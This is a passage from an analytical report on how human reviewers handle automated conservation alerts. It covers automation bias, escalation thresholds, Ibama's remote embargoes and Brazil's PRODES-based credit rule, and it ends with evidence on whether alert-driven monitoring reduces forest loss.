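| Mostly correct alerts | She approves what she opens, and real events lapse unopened | She rarely objects, and the few wrong actions go ahead |
| Mostly false alerts | She dismisses what she opens, including real events | She objects by habit, and wrong actions go ahead when she falls behind |

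Forest and poaching alerts belong in the left-hand column. The effect of the default follows mostly from logic, but the effect of precision depends on how people learn, and experiments on it have had mixed results.

### Experiments on approval

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Eleven of the experiments were in healthcare. Bond and colleagues (2018) gave 30 physicians electrocardiograms to interpret, some with an automated diagnosis. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a score they believed came from an AI system. In both experiments, a wrong diagnosis or score made the doctors much less accurate.

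| Readers | Accuracy without wrong output | Accuracy with wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology fellows | 85% | 42% |
| Other physicians | 86% | 27% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |

Expertise helped, but even the best group lost more than a third of its accuracy. The least experienced radiologists were more likely than the others to accept a risk score that was too high, while omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience. Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than noticing a false alarm.

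The 35 studies cannot show whether approval is more common than dismissal. Romeo and Conti searched for experiments on automation bias or over-reliance, and the usual measure in those experiments was agreement with incorrect advice, which does not count cases where people ignore correct advice. Three of the studies still found no automation bias. In one of them (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), participants made decisions about teachers' employment and followed the algorithm mainly when its advice matched their existing stereotypes.

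Some evidence supports the role of load. Cao and colleagues (2023) showed people a problem before showing them the AI's answer. People relied more on that answer when they had less time for the final decision, and trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look at the problem beforehand. The effect varied with the task, and people resisted the AI's suggestions better on spatial reasoning, even when they had to hurry.

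The electrocardiogram experiment is a problem for the precision hypothesis. When the physicians saw a single automated diagnosis, they followed it even though it was wrong half the time. If people adjusted to precision as the hypothesis predicts, the physicians should have started to ignore the advice. They may not have done so because precision affects behaviour only when people can observe it. A physician who doesn't learn the right answer after each case can't count the errors, so she relies on what she expects of such software.

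### Experiments on dismissal

Simulator studies of collision warnings have found that drivers comply less with systems that raise many false alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites several of these studies, but in its own experiment with filmed road scenes, participants ignored the warning sounds whether their reliability was high or low. It also cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same as false alarm rates varied, and one in which false alarms helped because people who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

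The best evidence against an automatic "cry wolf" effect comes from people at work. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues used real air traffic records to examine 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or reacting to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

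Those controllers had a great advantage over the park operator because they were watching the same aircraft on radar. They could tell for themselves whether an alert was true, and they often already knew what it reported. But the park operator learns of an intruder only through the alert. The controllers also received a much higher share of true alerts, 55% compared with 2.3% at the park.

Laboratory experiments often have the same limitation. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a mine-detection task with two versions of an automated aid. One version gave false alarms on 12% of the trials without a mine and the other on 24%, with misses adjusted so that both were right 83% of the time. Half of all trials contained a mine, so the aid's precision works out at 87% in the first version and 79% in the second. This careful design can show whether false alarms matter,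 but it reveals little about how someone responds when only one alert in 43 is real.

The hypothesis needs amending because people seem to respond to the precision they perceive, and they perceive it accurately only if they find out what happened. A park operator hears about it when she sends a patrol that finds nobody, but she usually hears nothing when she wrongly dismisses an alert about a poacher. A habit of dismissing alerts can therefore last for years uncorrected. An analyst who issues remote embargoes has a different source of correction, because a landowner with a valid permit has good reason to complain.

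### Reading an image with the answer in view

Satellite mapping offers a more direct test, because mappers have long had to decide whether the person checking a map may first see its labels, which could sway their judgment. CEOS's *Land Cover protocol* (2025), from the international committee that coordinates Earth-observation satellites, advises that experts producing reference data should not know how the map labels the places they examine. The interpreters in *Tree cover mapping based on Sentinel-2 images demonstrate high thematic accuracy* worked without the forest map for the same reason.

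*CESBIO OSO 2016 Final Validation Report* (Lhernould, 2018) gives results from both blind and unblinded checks of a land-cover map of France. One interpreter labelled 1,428 points from high-resolution images without knowing the map's labels. A second interpreter then reviewed the points where the first interpreter and the map disagreed, with both labels in view, and could choose either label or reject both. Measured against the blind labels, the 10-metre version of the map was 81.4% accurate, below its target of 85%. After the second review, its measured accuracy was 91.7%.

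Much of that rise comes from the procedure. The second interpreter never revisited points where the map and the first interpreter agreed, so the map's score could go up but not down. When both labels seemed plausible, the rules counted the map as correct. Still, some of the disagreements must have been mistakes in the first interpreter's blind labels. Radoux, Waldner and Bogaert (2019), in *How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data*, put the typical accuracy of human image interpretation at about 80%, with individuals ranging from 11% to 100%.

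A comparison within the same data is stronger evidence. The team also checked a 20-metre version of the map at the same points, starting from the same blind labels. On second look, the team sided with the 10-metre map in about 56% of its disagreements with the blind labels, by weight, and with the 20-metre map in 38%. The reference labels therefore changed depending on which map was being checked. Broadleaf forest made up 21.7% of the weighted sample in the blind reading, 19.9% in the check of the 10-metre map and 20.7% in the check of the 20-metre map. Pixel size can legitimately change the right answer at the edge of a wood, and the rule for plausible labels explains some of the remaining difference, but the actual land cover of France in 2016 was the same for both checks.

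The label mattered most where the image was ambiguous. The interpreters accepted 88.55% of the 10-metre map's water labels both before and after the second look, but the share of woody heath labels they accepted rose from 35% to 69%. In one of the report's examples, the first interpreter called a field cropland, while the map showed grassland. The second interpreter accepted grassland because the field might have been a temporary meadow between crops.

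A suggestion is unlikely to change how an analyst sees a fresh clear-cut in dense forest, which is more like water. It is more likely to influence judgements about selective logging, storm damage and the boundary of a half-cleared plot, which are more like heath. Ibama and MapBiomas analysts see those cases only after a detector has flagged them, and operators likewise receive camera-trap pictures already labelled "person". Potapov and colleagues found that MapBiomas's hand-checked map was the most precise of three, which suggests that its analysts do not simply accept every alert. The rest of the argument about rangers and enforcement analysts is inferred from evidence on mappers, doctors and pilots, who differ from them in training, time pressure and the consequences of a mistake.

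### Reviewers who stopped opening alerts

Some reviewers look elsewhere instead of approving or dismissing their alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes this at Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University research group that monitors up to five million data points a day on illness, hospital admissions and deaths. Delphi's three reviewers look for outbreaks and data errors. A standard statistical method, which flagged values far from their recent average, produced tens of thousands of alerts a day.

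The reviewers abandoned the alerts and inspected charts by hand, guided by intuition and what they had heard on the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions. They also complained that when the alerts they opened were dull, they could not tell whether it was a quiet day or someone had set the thresholds badly, a problem a park operator would recognise. Because every alert looked equally urgent, they had no good way to decide when to stop reading.

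This is large-scale dismissal, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the number of alerts from the effect of their precision, which it does not report. The reviewers also didn't have to use the system for a set time. An agency can order its staff to open every alert, but they may then click through quickly instead of inspecting each one manually.

The group replaced the alerts with a list ranked by how far each value departed from the software's prediction. Reviewers could start at the top and stop when the entries no longer seemed worth their time. Over three months, they recorded events 54 times as fast as with the manual inspection they had fallen back on, and up to 49 in a session compared with one or two. These figures do not compare the new system with working through the alert list. A ranked list without the new interface also did much better than manual inspection, and the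 finished system was about five times as fast as that list.

The reviewers recorded events faster, but they may not have recorded a larger share of them. Joshi and colleagues had no independent list of outbreaks, so they could not count the ones the reviewers still missed. Some of the reviewers had also helped design the system and may have worked harder with it. The result is good evidence that people will return to a list they had given up on if its order makes sense to them, but much weaker evidence about sensitivity, the share of outbreaks that reviewers catch.

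### Judging before the label appears

One remedy for automation bias is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the software's assessment, and experiments partly support this. According to Romeo and Conti's review, Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw an AI's suggestion before forming a judgement were significantly more likely to go along with a wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of forcing people to think, including having them first decide without help. Taken together, the three reduced agreement with wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants liked these versions least, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a screen.

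Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall than those who judged first, although wrong answers misled them more. Doctors who judged first tended either to cling to their original view or, when the AI agreed with them, to trust it too much afterwards. If software is usually right, hiding its answer at first protects against a rare error but can reduce the help it gives the rest of the time.

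*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* favours using the computer as a check when targets are rare. People missed 21% of cancers when they used the computer's cues to confirm a search, compared with 32% in an interactive mode, and they raised no more false alarms. The two figures come from separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap.

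The European Environment Agency's *The thematic accuracy of Corine land cover 2000* (2006) describes a procedure that a forest agency could copy. An expert labelled each place from satellite images and ground photographs, and the software locked the answer. The software then showed the map's outline without its label and locked the expert's second answer too. The map's label appeared only after that. To catch experts who changed their minds to suit the label, the procedure sent a case to a second expert if the first declared a clear agreement although neither locked answer matched the map. The second expert judged the case without seeing the earlier decisions.

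Ibama could manage something like this for remote embargoes. If a blind reading added ten minutes to each of the 3,824 patches it embargoed remotely in a year, it would add about 640 hours of work, or 80 working days. Blind judgement is harder to arrange in the park's control room, because the operator receives only pictures in which the classifier has detected a person. The park would have to mix in pictures that the classifier had rejected, and reviewing each of those would take time from an operator who has little to spare.

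### Test alerts with known answers

A manager can also insert test alerts with known answers and record how the reviewer handles them. Airport security has long used this method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and notifies the screener afterwards. In a park, the test pictures would show rangers dressed as intruders, photographed by the park's own cameras at dusk and in the rain.

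Five test pictures a day would raise the operator's load from 205 alerts to 210 and the mean time to a decision from 14 minutes to 16. Over 30 shifts, she would judge 150 test pictures. If she dismissed 15, her miss rate would be about 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 6% to 16%. The park would then have the baseline that Ray and colleagues ask for, which random audits of discarded alerts can't provide because they check the filter rather than the operator. A fall from 90% correct to 70% a few months later would be far too large to put down to chance.

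The tests might improve her performance as well as measure it. They double the share of alerts that show someone who needs a response, from 2.3% to 4.7%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect somewhat. They also tell her promptly when she has wrongly dismissed an alert, feedback she doesn't get when she dismisses a real poacher. It is uncertain how large either benefit would be in a control room, and a badly designed test could do harm. If the test pictures all look alike, she will learn to spot them. She may also hesitate over a real man with a rifle if she suspects he is a colleague posing for a test. The software should therefore reveal the test as soon as she decides, before any patrol leaves, and she should have to treat every picture as real until then.

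Where most alerts are correct, the useful way to test a reviewer is to send a false one. An analyst who reviews ten clearings a day could receive one false outline every two days, drawn over standing forest or land with a valid permit. In 200 working days she would see 100 of them. If she rejected every one, her supervisor could be 95% confident that she lets through fewer than about 3% of errors of that type. The system must remove each test case before it can lead to an embargo.

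### Explanations, warnings and rotation

Explanations are a popular remedy, but they have a poor record. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists heatmaps highlighting suspicious areas of mammograms. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists looked at the highlighted areas and neglected the others. Similarly, a box around the "person" in a camera-trap picture could speed up easy cases but draw the operator's attention away from a second person outside the box. In other experiments that Romeo and Conti review, complex explanations added to people's mental load, and very simple ones made them more vulnerable to wrong advice.

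Telling people about the software's errors seems to work better than explaining its reasoning. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that users of a hiring tool checked its recommendations more thoroughly when they knew it could be wrong, and that this checking led to better decisions. Reminding users of their responsibility had no significant effect. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022), people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A new analyst might therefore study the detector's known mistakes first and then its successes.

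Research on vigilance supports rotating reviewers. Radoux and colleagues note that image interpreters' performance drops over long, monotonous tasks, that the drops are hard to predict for any one person, and that using more than one interpreter reduces them. A park could swap its operator with a colleague every two hours at little cost. This should help with tiredness, but it won't stop the "cry wolf" effect, because the colleague gets the same alerts and will learn just as quickly that 42 in 43 are false.

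## When an alert should lead to action

A park operator should call a patrol when she is sure she sees a poacher, but with most alerts she can't be sure whether she is seeing a poacher or grass. An escalation threshold is the level of confidence or severity at which an alert moves to a step that uses more resources or has more serious consequences, such as human review, a patrol or a legal sanction. The same alert can go through several thresholds in turn, and each depends on how serious a mistake would be at that step.

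### Ignoring, reviewing or acting

Let p be the probability that an alert is right, meaning that it shows a real event that calls for action. Let M be the loss from ignoring such an event, F the loss from acting on a wrong alert, and r the loss from carrying out a review, all in the same units. Assume for now that a review always shows whether the alert is right.

Ignoring the alert does harm only if the alert is right, so its expected cost is pM. Acting at once does harm only if the alert is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. A review costs r either way. It is cheaper than ignoring the alert if r is less than pM, and cheaper than acting at once if r is less than (1 − p)F. Review is therefore the best choice when

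r/M < p < 1 − r/F

The agency should ignore alerts below that range and act without a review on alerts above it. The next table uses M = 100 and F = 50.

| Cost of a review | Ignore if p is below | Act without review if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 33.3 or more | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two limits meet when r reaches MF/(M + F), or about 33. Above that value, review is never the best choice, and the agency should act whenever p exceeds F/(M + F), which is one third here.

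The cost of a review, r, includes the reviewer's wage and, on a busy desk, the time taken from other alerts, so it rises with the load. As r rises, the range of alerts worth reviewing shrinks from both ends. An overloaded agency that weighs its costs correctly will therefore both dismiss more alerts and act on more alerts without review, even if its reviewers are not tired or biased.

At the park, only 2.3% of alerts show an intruder. By this formula, an alert is worth the operator's attention only if losing two minutes of her time does less than 2.3% of the harm of missing an intruder. It probably does if the intruder is hunting rhinos.

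### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers miss some events and pass on some false alerts. Suppose a reviewer recognises a share a of the alerts that are right and wrongly passes on a share c of those that are wrong. A review then costs r + p(1 − a)M + (1 − p)cF, and the range in which it is the best choice becomes

(r + cF)/(aM + cF) < p < [(1 − c)F − r]/[(1 − c)F + (1 − a)M]

With r at 5 and the other costs as before, the range narrows quickly.

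| Reviewer | Right alerts recognised | Wrong alerts passed on | Review if p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.05 and 0.90 |
| Good | 90% | 5% | 0.08 and 0.74 |
| Tired | 70% | 20% | 0.19 and 0.50 |

The upper limit falls more than the lower limit rises. If the good reviewer checks 100 alerts and 85 are right, she cancels an average of 8.5 correct actions, which costs 850, and prevents 14.25 wrong ones, which saves about 712. Even if her time were free, the agency would do better to act on all 100 alerts without review.

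The maximum value of a review also falls, from 33.3 to 33.3 × (a − c). That is about 28 for the good reviewer and 17 for the tired one. If a reviewer gives every alert the same answer, a equals c and the review is worth nothing.

These results depend on M and F, and people disagree about both. The formula also treats a wrongful sanction as one more harm to add up, while a court may hold that the state owes a person a hearing whatever the total. Both disagreements appear in two disputes in Brazil over what the government may do with a satellite map.

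### How Ibama embargoes land from a desk

In the technical note that the Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima sent to the Senate, Ibama explains how it embargoes land remotely. The agency starts with the cleared patches on PRODES, INPE's annual deforestation map. It checks federal and state databases for a permit and the rural land registry for a declared owner. If it finds no permit, it embargoes the patch at once, and the owner can contest the order afterwards.

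A 2024 decree lets one embargo order cover many patches with the same type of offence. Ibama groups the patches by municipality and publishes the order in the federal gazette and on its website, because it often doesn't know who occupies the land. By December 2025, when Ibama wrote the note, its collective orders covered 3,830 properties in five Amazonian states, from 28 in Mato Grosso to 1,636 in Pará. The embargoed properties are under 2% of those registered in Acre and under 0.5% in Pará. Ibama argues that its targeting must therefore be precise, but 1,636 properties chosen at random in Pará would be the same share.

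The embargo is legally a precaution rather than a penalty, so Ibama doesn't have to prove fault first, and the order binds whoever owns the land, including someone who bought it after the clearing. Fines come later, in a separate case against a named person. But banks cannot lend for an embargoed area, and slaughterhouses and grain traders may drop the owner as a supplier, as Mongabay reported. Ibama accepts that an embargo on one patch can affect the owner's wider access to credit, depending on the size of the farm and the bank's rules, and it publicises embargoes partly to restrict credit. F can therefore be large even though the embargo is not legally a penalty.

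The threshold formula gives some support to Ibama's procedure. If about 98.5% of what PRODES marks in the Amazon is real clearing, and about nine tenths of clearing there has no permit, then p is about 0.89 before anyone checks for a permit. With r at 5, that is just inside the range where checking for a permit is worthwhile. If the permit databases are complete, the check raises p to about 0.98, well above the level at which the agency should act. Another review would be worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong embargo were above 250, or two and a half times the harm from a missed illegal clearing. Many farmers would say that a wrong embargo on their own farm does that much harm.

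The completeness of the databases is the weakest of these numbers, because a permit that a state agency never uploaded looks the same to Ibama as no permit at all.

### Notice before the order or after it

In May 2025, politicians and farmers from Pará travelled to Brasília to protest against embargoes on 544 properties in Altamira, a municipality with some of the Amazon's heaviest forest clearing. Their complaint helped produce a bill by the federal deputy Lucio Mosquini, PL 2564/2025, which originally would have banned remote embargoes. The Chamber of Deputies passed a softer version in May 2026. According to an analysis that month by Observatório do Clima (2026), a network of environmental organisations, this version would allow embargoes based on remote detection but require the agency to notify the accused first, so that they could submit explanations and documents.

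The Senate received the bill in June. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2025), it has to pass through the constitution and justice committee and then the environment committee. On 18 August 2026, the first committee assigned Senator Jaques Wagner to write a report on it.

Supporters of the bill want owners to have a chance to defend themselves before they lose anything. An owner may hold a permit that Ibama didn't find, or the patch may lie on a neighbour's land. The Senate's agriculture committee had already asked Ibama to stop issuing embargoes without valid notice to an identified person, and to try warnings first where the damage is reversible. It also objected to notice by gazette, which a farmer in Altamira is unlikely to read.

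Ibama replies that it faces thousands of patches a year and that personal notice in remote areas would be impracticable. People would remove the timber and plant pasture before each case finished. Observatório do Clima adds that the delay would do the most harm on invaded public land, where there may be no recorded occupant to notify. Remote orders also let a small staff cover far more land in a day than field visits do.

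The dispute partly comes down to another threshold. Let D be the harm that continues while the agency waits for a defence, and W the cost of a wrong order until someone lifts it. Issuing the order first is better when pD exceeds (1 − p)W, or

W/D < p/(1 − p)

When p is 0.98, the right-hand side is 49. Anyone who accepts that value of p and still wants notice before an order must believe that a wrong order does more than 49 times as much harm as the delay. When p is 0.90, the ratio falls to nine. A good part of the argument is therefore about how often Ibama is wrong, and a published count of the embargoes it later lifted as mistaken would help settle it.

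D varies even more than p. In an INPE guide, *O uso dos dados do Prodes para avaliar a conformidade ambiental*, Almeida, Amaral and colleagues (2026) explain that the PRODES year runs from August to July and that INPE estimates the annual rate at the end of the calendar year. A patch felled in August 2024 could therefore first appear on the map more than a year later. The embargo cannot save those trees, and waiting a few more weeks would do the forest little further harm. Ibama's argument about speed is much stronger for clearing that is still in progress, which DETER can show within days or weeks.

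Ibama has some reason to act quickly even on old clearing. An owner with advance warning can sell the crop or take out a loan before the embargo, and the agency may need months to find the owner. The case for notice is still good for a two-year-old pasture with a known owner, but the bill would require the same notice for a fresh clearing on invaded public land, where the case is poor.

For now the Supreme Court has sided with Ibama. In October 2025 it suspended more than 20 lawsuits against the embargoes, and in November it clarified that Ibama could continue as long as each person gets a right of reply, which may come after the order. The suspension also covers rulings that lower courts had already made in those cases. This lets Ibama keep imposing embargoes quickly, but any owner in those cases who was embargoed by mistake has to wait longer for a court to correct it.

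### Clearing on the map, credit at the bank

The second dispute is about a rule that gives no official the role Ibama has. In December 2024 the National Monetary Council, made up of the finance minister, the planning minister and the head of the central bank, told banks to check PRODES before granting farm loans from subsidised or earmarked funds. If the PRODES map shows clearing on the property after 31 July 2019, the borrower has to prove that the clearing was lawful or that the property is being brought into compliance.

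The environment ministry (Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima) prepares the list that banks consult. According to its *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia*, it lays the PRODES patches over the property boundaries in the rural land registry and adds up the overlap. A property goes on the list if the total exceeds 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, five in the Cerrado savannah and the Pantanal wetland, or two in the other biomes. The ministry states that an overlap creates no presumption of illegality, but in practice a bank must refuse the loan unless the borrower produces the right papers, which is hard to distinguish from such a presumption.

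Almeida and colleagues explain that PRODES records clearing whether or not the owner had a permit, and that INPE removes a patch from the map only if its outline doesn't match the satellite images. How likely a flagged owner is to have broken the law therefore depends mostly on how common permits are in that state. MapBiomas measured authorised clearing by area, so its figures are only a rough guide to the odds for one farm. But if the same shares applied to farms, 1,000 flagged properties in Pará would include 13 lawful owners who had to produce their permits, and 1,000 in Tocantins would include 686.

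With the costs used above, a bank could reasonably refuse credit at once in Pará, but in Tocantins someone should check first. The rule treats both states the same. Ibama checks for a permit before it embargoes land. The ministry's method omits this check, although its own agency has access to the federal database. Adding the check would remove many of the lawful owners from the list before any bank saw their names.

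### What growers complain about

Farm organisations object to the missing permit check and to errors in the map. *Nota Técnica CNA Nº 09/2026* (Goulart, Rios and Ananias, 2026) presents the case for the CNA, Brazil's national farm confederation. It describes growers who lost access to credit or insurance after removing an old orchard, preparing fallow land for planting, or replacing eucalyptus with coffee, none of which involves clearing native vegetation. It doesn't count such cases, so the examples show that the errors happen but not how often.

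In a request to the agriculture minister, the cotton growers' association Abrapa (2026) cites an estimate that more than five million rural producers could be wrongly flagged. That estimate is not credible, because INPE has mapped only about 6.5 million patches of clearing since 2001, and the rule counts only those after July 2019. Almost every one of those patches would have to be wrong, and many would have to lie across several farms.

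INPE answered the criticism in INPE's *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026). Up to 2024, people had contested only 683 of those 6.5 million patches. INPE removed 2.48% of the contested ones, or 17, left 26% unchanged and gave 43% a new date. It also cites overall accuracy above 94% in every case analysed, a poor guide to false positives when clearing is rare. (The same note gives 88% for the Atlantic Forest when the test includes older clearing.)

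The complaint figures are weaker evidence than they look. Before the credit rule, most owners had little reason to examine the map or contest it. An owner with a permit had no grounds to ask for a correction, so the figures leave out the growers' main grievance. INPE also changed the date of nearly 300 contested patches. Dates matter because a clearing from 2018 that the map places in 2020 would wrongly trigger a credit check.

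Property boundaries can cause errors even where the map is right. Owners draw the boundaries themselves, and the authorities have analysed and validated 7.2% of registry entries, according to Goulart and colleagues. INPE's guide recommends comparing the overlap with a 60-metre strip inside the property line to allow for small misalignments, but the ministry describes its method as a simple intersection of the two maps. A 60-metre misalignment along a kilometre of boundary covers six hectares, which is enough to put a farm in the Cerrado on the list because of its neighbour's clearing.

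André Nassar, who heads the soy processors' association Abiove, takes a position between the growers and INPE. Nassar (2026) writes in *Paradoxo do Prodes, eficiência no monitoramento, lentidão na regularização* that false positives are, in his experience, exceptions in the Amazon, but he accepts the growers' claim that they recur in the Cerrado. He calls PRODES perhaps the best system of its kind in the world and thinks the government should match its data with permits before publishing the result. He sees the lack of a quick way for producers to regain credit as the rule's biggest fault. His members buy soy and have to avoid illegally cleared farms, so they benefit from a reliable public list, but they also want suppliers to return quickly.

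### How an owner lifts a block

The remedy depends on what went wrong.

| Situation | What the owner can show | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful clearing | A clearing permit or an equivalent authorisation | The bank |
| Unlawful clearing that the owner is putting right | A signed commitment with the state environmental agency, or a recovery plan | The agency, then the bank |
| No clearing after July 2019, or a wrong outline | A technical report | The bank, or INPE if the map needs changing |

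An owner can easily choose the wrong route. INPE will not accept a permit as grounds for removing a patch, and a bank cannot correct the map that the next lender will use. Nassar says that INPE takes so long to report on a suspected error that the producer can lose the loan.

AIBA's *Novas Regras do Crédito Rural com Base no PRODES/INPE* (2026), a notice from a farmers' association in Bahia, warned members that banks might block credit automatically even where the clearing was legal. It also advised them to take their papers to the bank 60 to 90 days before they needed the money, and to go to court as a last resort. This advice is sensible for a large farm with a lawyer, but a smallholder who learns of the problem when the bank refuses the loan may miss the planting season.

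The council has postponed the rule twice. The latest dates are in the Banco Central do Brasil's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026). They depend on a farm's size in fiscal modules, a unit of land whose size varies by municipality.

| Size of property | Original start | Start after first delay | Start after second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15 modules | January 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 4 January 2027 |
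| More than 4 and up to 15 | January 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Up to 4 modules | January 2026 | 4 January 2027 | 3 January 2028 |

The rule applied to the larger farms for about six weeks before the council withdrew it in May 2026. Two proposals in Congress could weaken or cancel it before it returns. One would, according to Nassar, bar the use of PRODES for this purpose, and the other would strike down the council's resolutions.

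Delay also does harm. Bronoski (2026), in *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT*, reports that the news organisation Repórter Brasil found farms in Mato Grosso that continued to receive subsidised credit despite records of illegal clearing. Banks could have refused those loans if the rule had started in January. The investigation identifies particular farms and doesn't estimate the total public money going to illegal clearers. But it shows that during a postponement, public money keeps reaching owners who broke the law as well as those whom the map wrongly flags.

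The government could use the extra months to add permits to the list, apply INPE's boundary allowance and hire people to answer disputes. If it does none of these, the same lawful owners will face the same problem in 2027.

### Reversing a mistake

The cost of a wrong action depends heavily on how long it lasts. It can be written as

F = F₀ + dT

where F₀ is the loss that no correction can undo, d is the loss for each day the measure stays in place, and T is the number of days until someone lifts it. Suppose F₀ is zero and d is 0.5, with M at 100 and a perfect review at 5.

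| Days until correction | Cost of a wrong action | Act without review if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 365 | 182.5 | 0.97 |

An agency that corrects errors within three weeks can justify acting on much weaker evidence than one that takes a year, so a satellite map might be good enough for the first agency but not for the second.

The low threshold in the top row is justified only while appeals stay fast. If the agency issued 4,000 orders that were each only 50% likely to be right, about 2,000 would be wrong, compared with 400 at 90%. Most of the wrongly accused would appeal. An office that could settle 400 appeals in three weeks would fall far behind with 2,000, and T would rise until the low threshold was no longer justified. An agency that lowers its threshold because appeals are fast would therefore need to add people to hear them.

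The daily loss also changes over time. A farmer may lose little if credit is restored a week before planting, but may lose the season if it comes a week later. That loss belongs in F₀ and is a reason to tighten deadlines as planting approaches.

Some measures cannot be undone. Ibama's agents often burn dredges and backhoes at illegal mines because they have no practical way to remove them from the forest. F₀ is then the full value of the machine, so the agents need to be nearly certain, and they usually can be because they are standing in the mine. A satellite alert alone would be far too weak to justify burning a machine, though it may be enough to send the agents. A park can likewise rank its responses by how much evidence each one needs. An unnecessary patrol wastes some hours, so a blurred picture may justify one, but an arrest needs much better evidence.

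The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the owner bears it, a lawful farmer with a missing permit stays blocked, whereas if the state bears it, an illegal clearer gets the loan when nobody has time to prepare a case. Putting the burden on the owner does much more damage where most clearing is lawful, as in Tocantins, than where nearly all of it is illegal, as in Pará. Who can get the evidence more easily also matters. The state issued the permits and INPE holds the old images, so asking a smallholder to pay for a technical report often puts the work on the person least able to do it. A large company with its own surveyors can produce the evidence more easily than a smallholder can.

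Another bill, PL 6531/2025, concerns how quickly owners of embargoed land can have penalties lifted. The Senate passed it on 2 September 2026, and Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 6531, de 2025* (2025) records that it went to the Chamber two days later. An owner could ask to sign an agreement to repair the damage. If the environmental agency didn't answer within 60 days, economic penalties such as the credit block would lapse automatically, according to Senado Notícias' *Vai à Câmara projeto que facilita desembargo de área com infração ambiental* (2026). The bill's author, Senator Sérgio Petecão, argues that small producers cannot work while they wait.

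Petecão's deadline would give a slow agency a reason to hurry, but it treats good and bad requests alike. Suppose an agency can answer 1,000 requests in 60 days and 3,000 owners apply. The blocks on the other 2,000 would lapse whether or not those owners ever meant to restore anything, so owners would benefit from applying at the same time. Ibama takes the opposite view of its own licensing delays, arguing that an owner whose permit is late must go to court and may not start clearing. That approach harms owners with sound cases when the agency is slow. Petecão's would protect them from delay but harm the public by also lifting blocks for owners who don't intend to restore their land. Lifting the block at the deadline only for owners who had already filed a credible recovery plan would reduce the harm to the public while still protecting owners with sound cases.

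### A legal duty of human supervision

PL 1297/2026, a bill on AI, sensors and drones that a Senate committee approved on 4 November 2026, would require human supervision for decisions with legal effects. If that means a review of each case, the requirement would raise the upper threshold to 100%, because no alert would be certain enough to act on alone. The bill would also create a national policy for using these technologies in environmental protection and a national system of digital environmental evidence, and set limits on the use of data. Senado Federal also reports that the technology would not replace environmental licences or clearing permits. The bill goes next to the environment committee.

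With a perfect reviewer, the net loss from such a duty is at most r for each alert above 1 − r/F, because each review also has some chance of preventing a wrong action. That loss is small if the check takes minutes and the sanction can take away someone's farm. The duty is also a reasonable safeguard when nobody knows F well, or when the people who set the threshold won't suffer the consequences of a wrong action. But the calculation for fallible reviewers still applies. If most alerts are right, a tired reviewer could cancel more justified sanctions than mistaken ones, and a reviewer who approves everything would add only delay.

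The duty might change little about Ibama's embargoes, since an official already decides on them. It could matter more for farm credit, where software compares two maps and a bank employee asks for papers without judging whether the clearing was real. Yet the ministry could argue that its list is not a decision, because an overlap does not imply illegality, and the bank could argue that it only follows the list. In a collective embargo, one signature can cover several hundred properties, and the owners gain little from human supervision unless someone has looked at each patch.

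## Whether reviewed alerts reduce forest loss and poaching

A good escalation threshold protects a forest only if the action that follows changes what people do there. To find out whether a small staff with more alerts than it can handle still protects more than it would without them, researchers need to compare places that had alerts with similar places that had none or fewer. Deforestation totals alone are not enough, because they also change with beef prices, weather and changes of government. Such comparisons exist for forests, but they are scarce for poaching, and none of the poaching comparisons tests real-time alerts.

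### Alerts for people near the forest

*Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) describes the most direct test, a randomised trial in Loreto, in the Peruvian Amazon. Leaders of Indigenous federations chose 76 communities that seemed interested, reachable and safe. A public lottery then assigned 39 to a monitoring programme and 37 to a control group. Each community in the programme selected three monitors, who received training, a smartphone map, monthly satellite alerts and pay for a monthly patrol. The community decided how to respond to their findings, for example by confronting the people clearing the forest or calling the authorities.

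| Period | Estimated change in tree cover loss per community | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First year, all communities | −8.4 ha | −19.4 to +2.6 |
| First year, half with the most past clearing | −22.0 ha | −46.3 to +2.3 |
| Second year, all communities | −3.3 ha | −13.6 to +7.0 |

Rainforest Foundation US (2021), the charity that designed and ran the programme, announced that forest loss fell by 52% in the first year and 21% in the second. These figures fairly summarise the central estimates, but all three intervals include zero. The first-year interval is so wide that one end exceeds the control communities' average loss of about 16 hectares.

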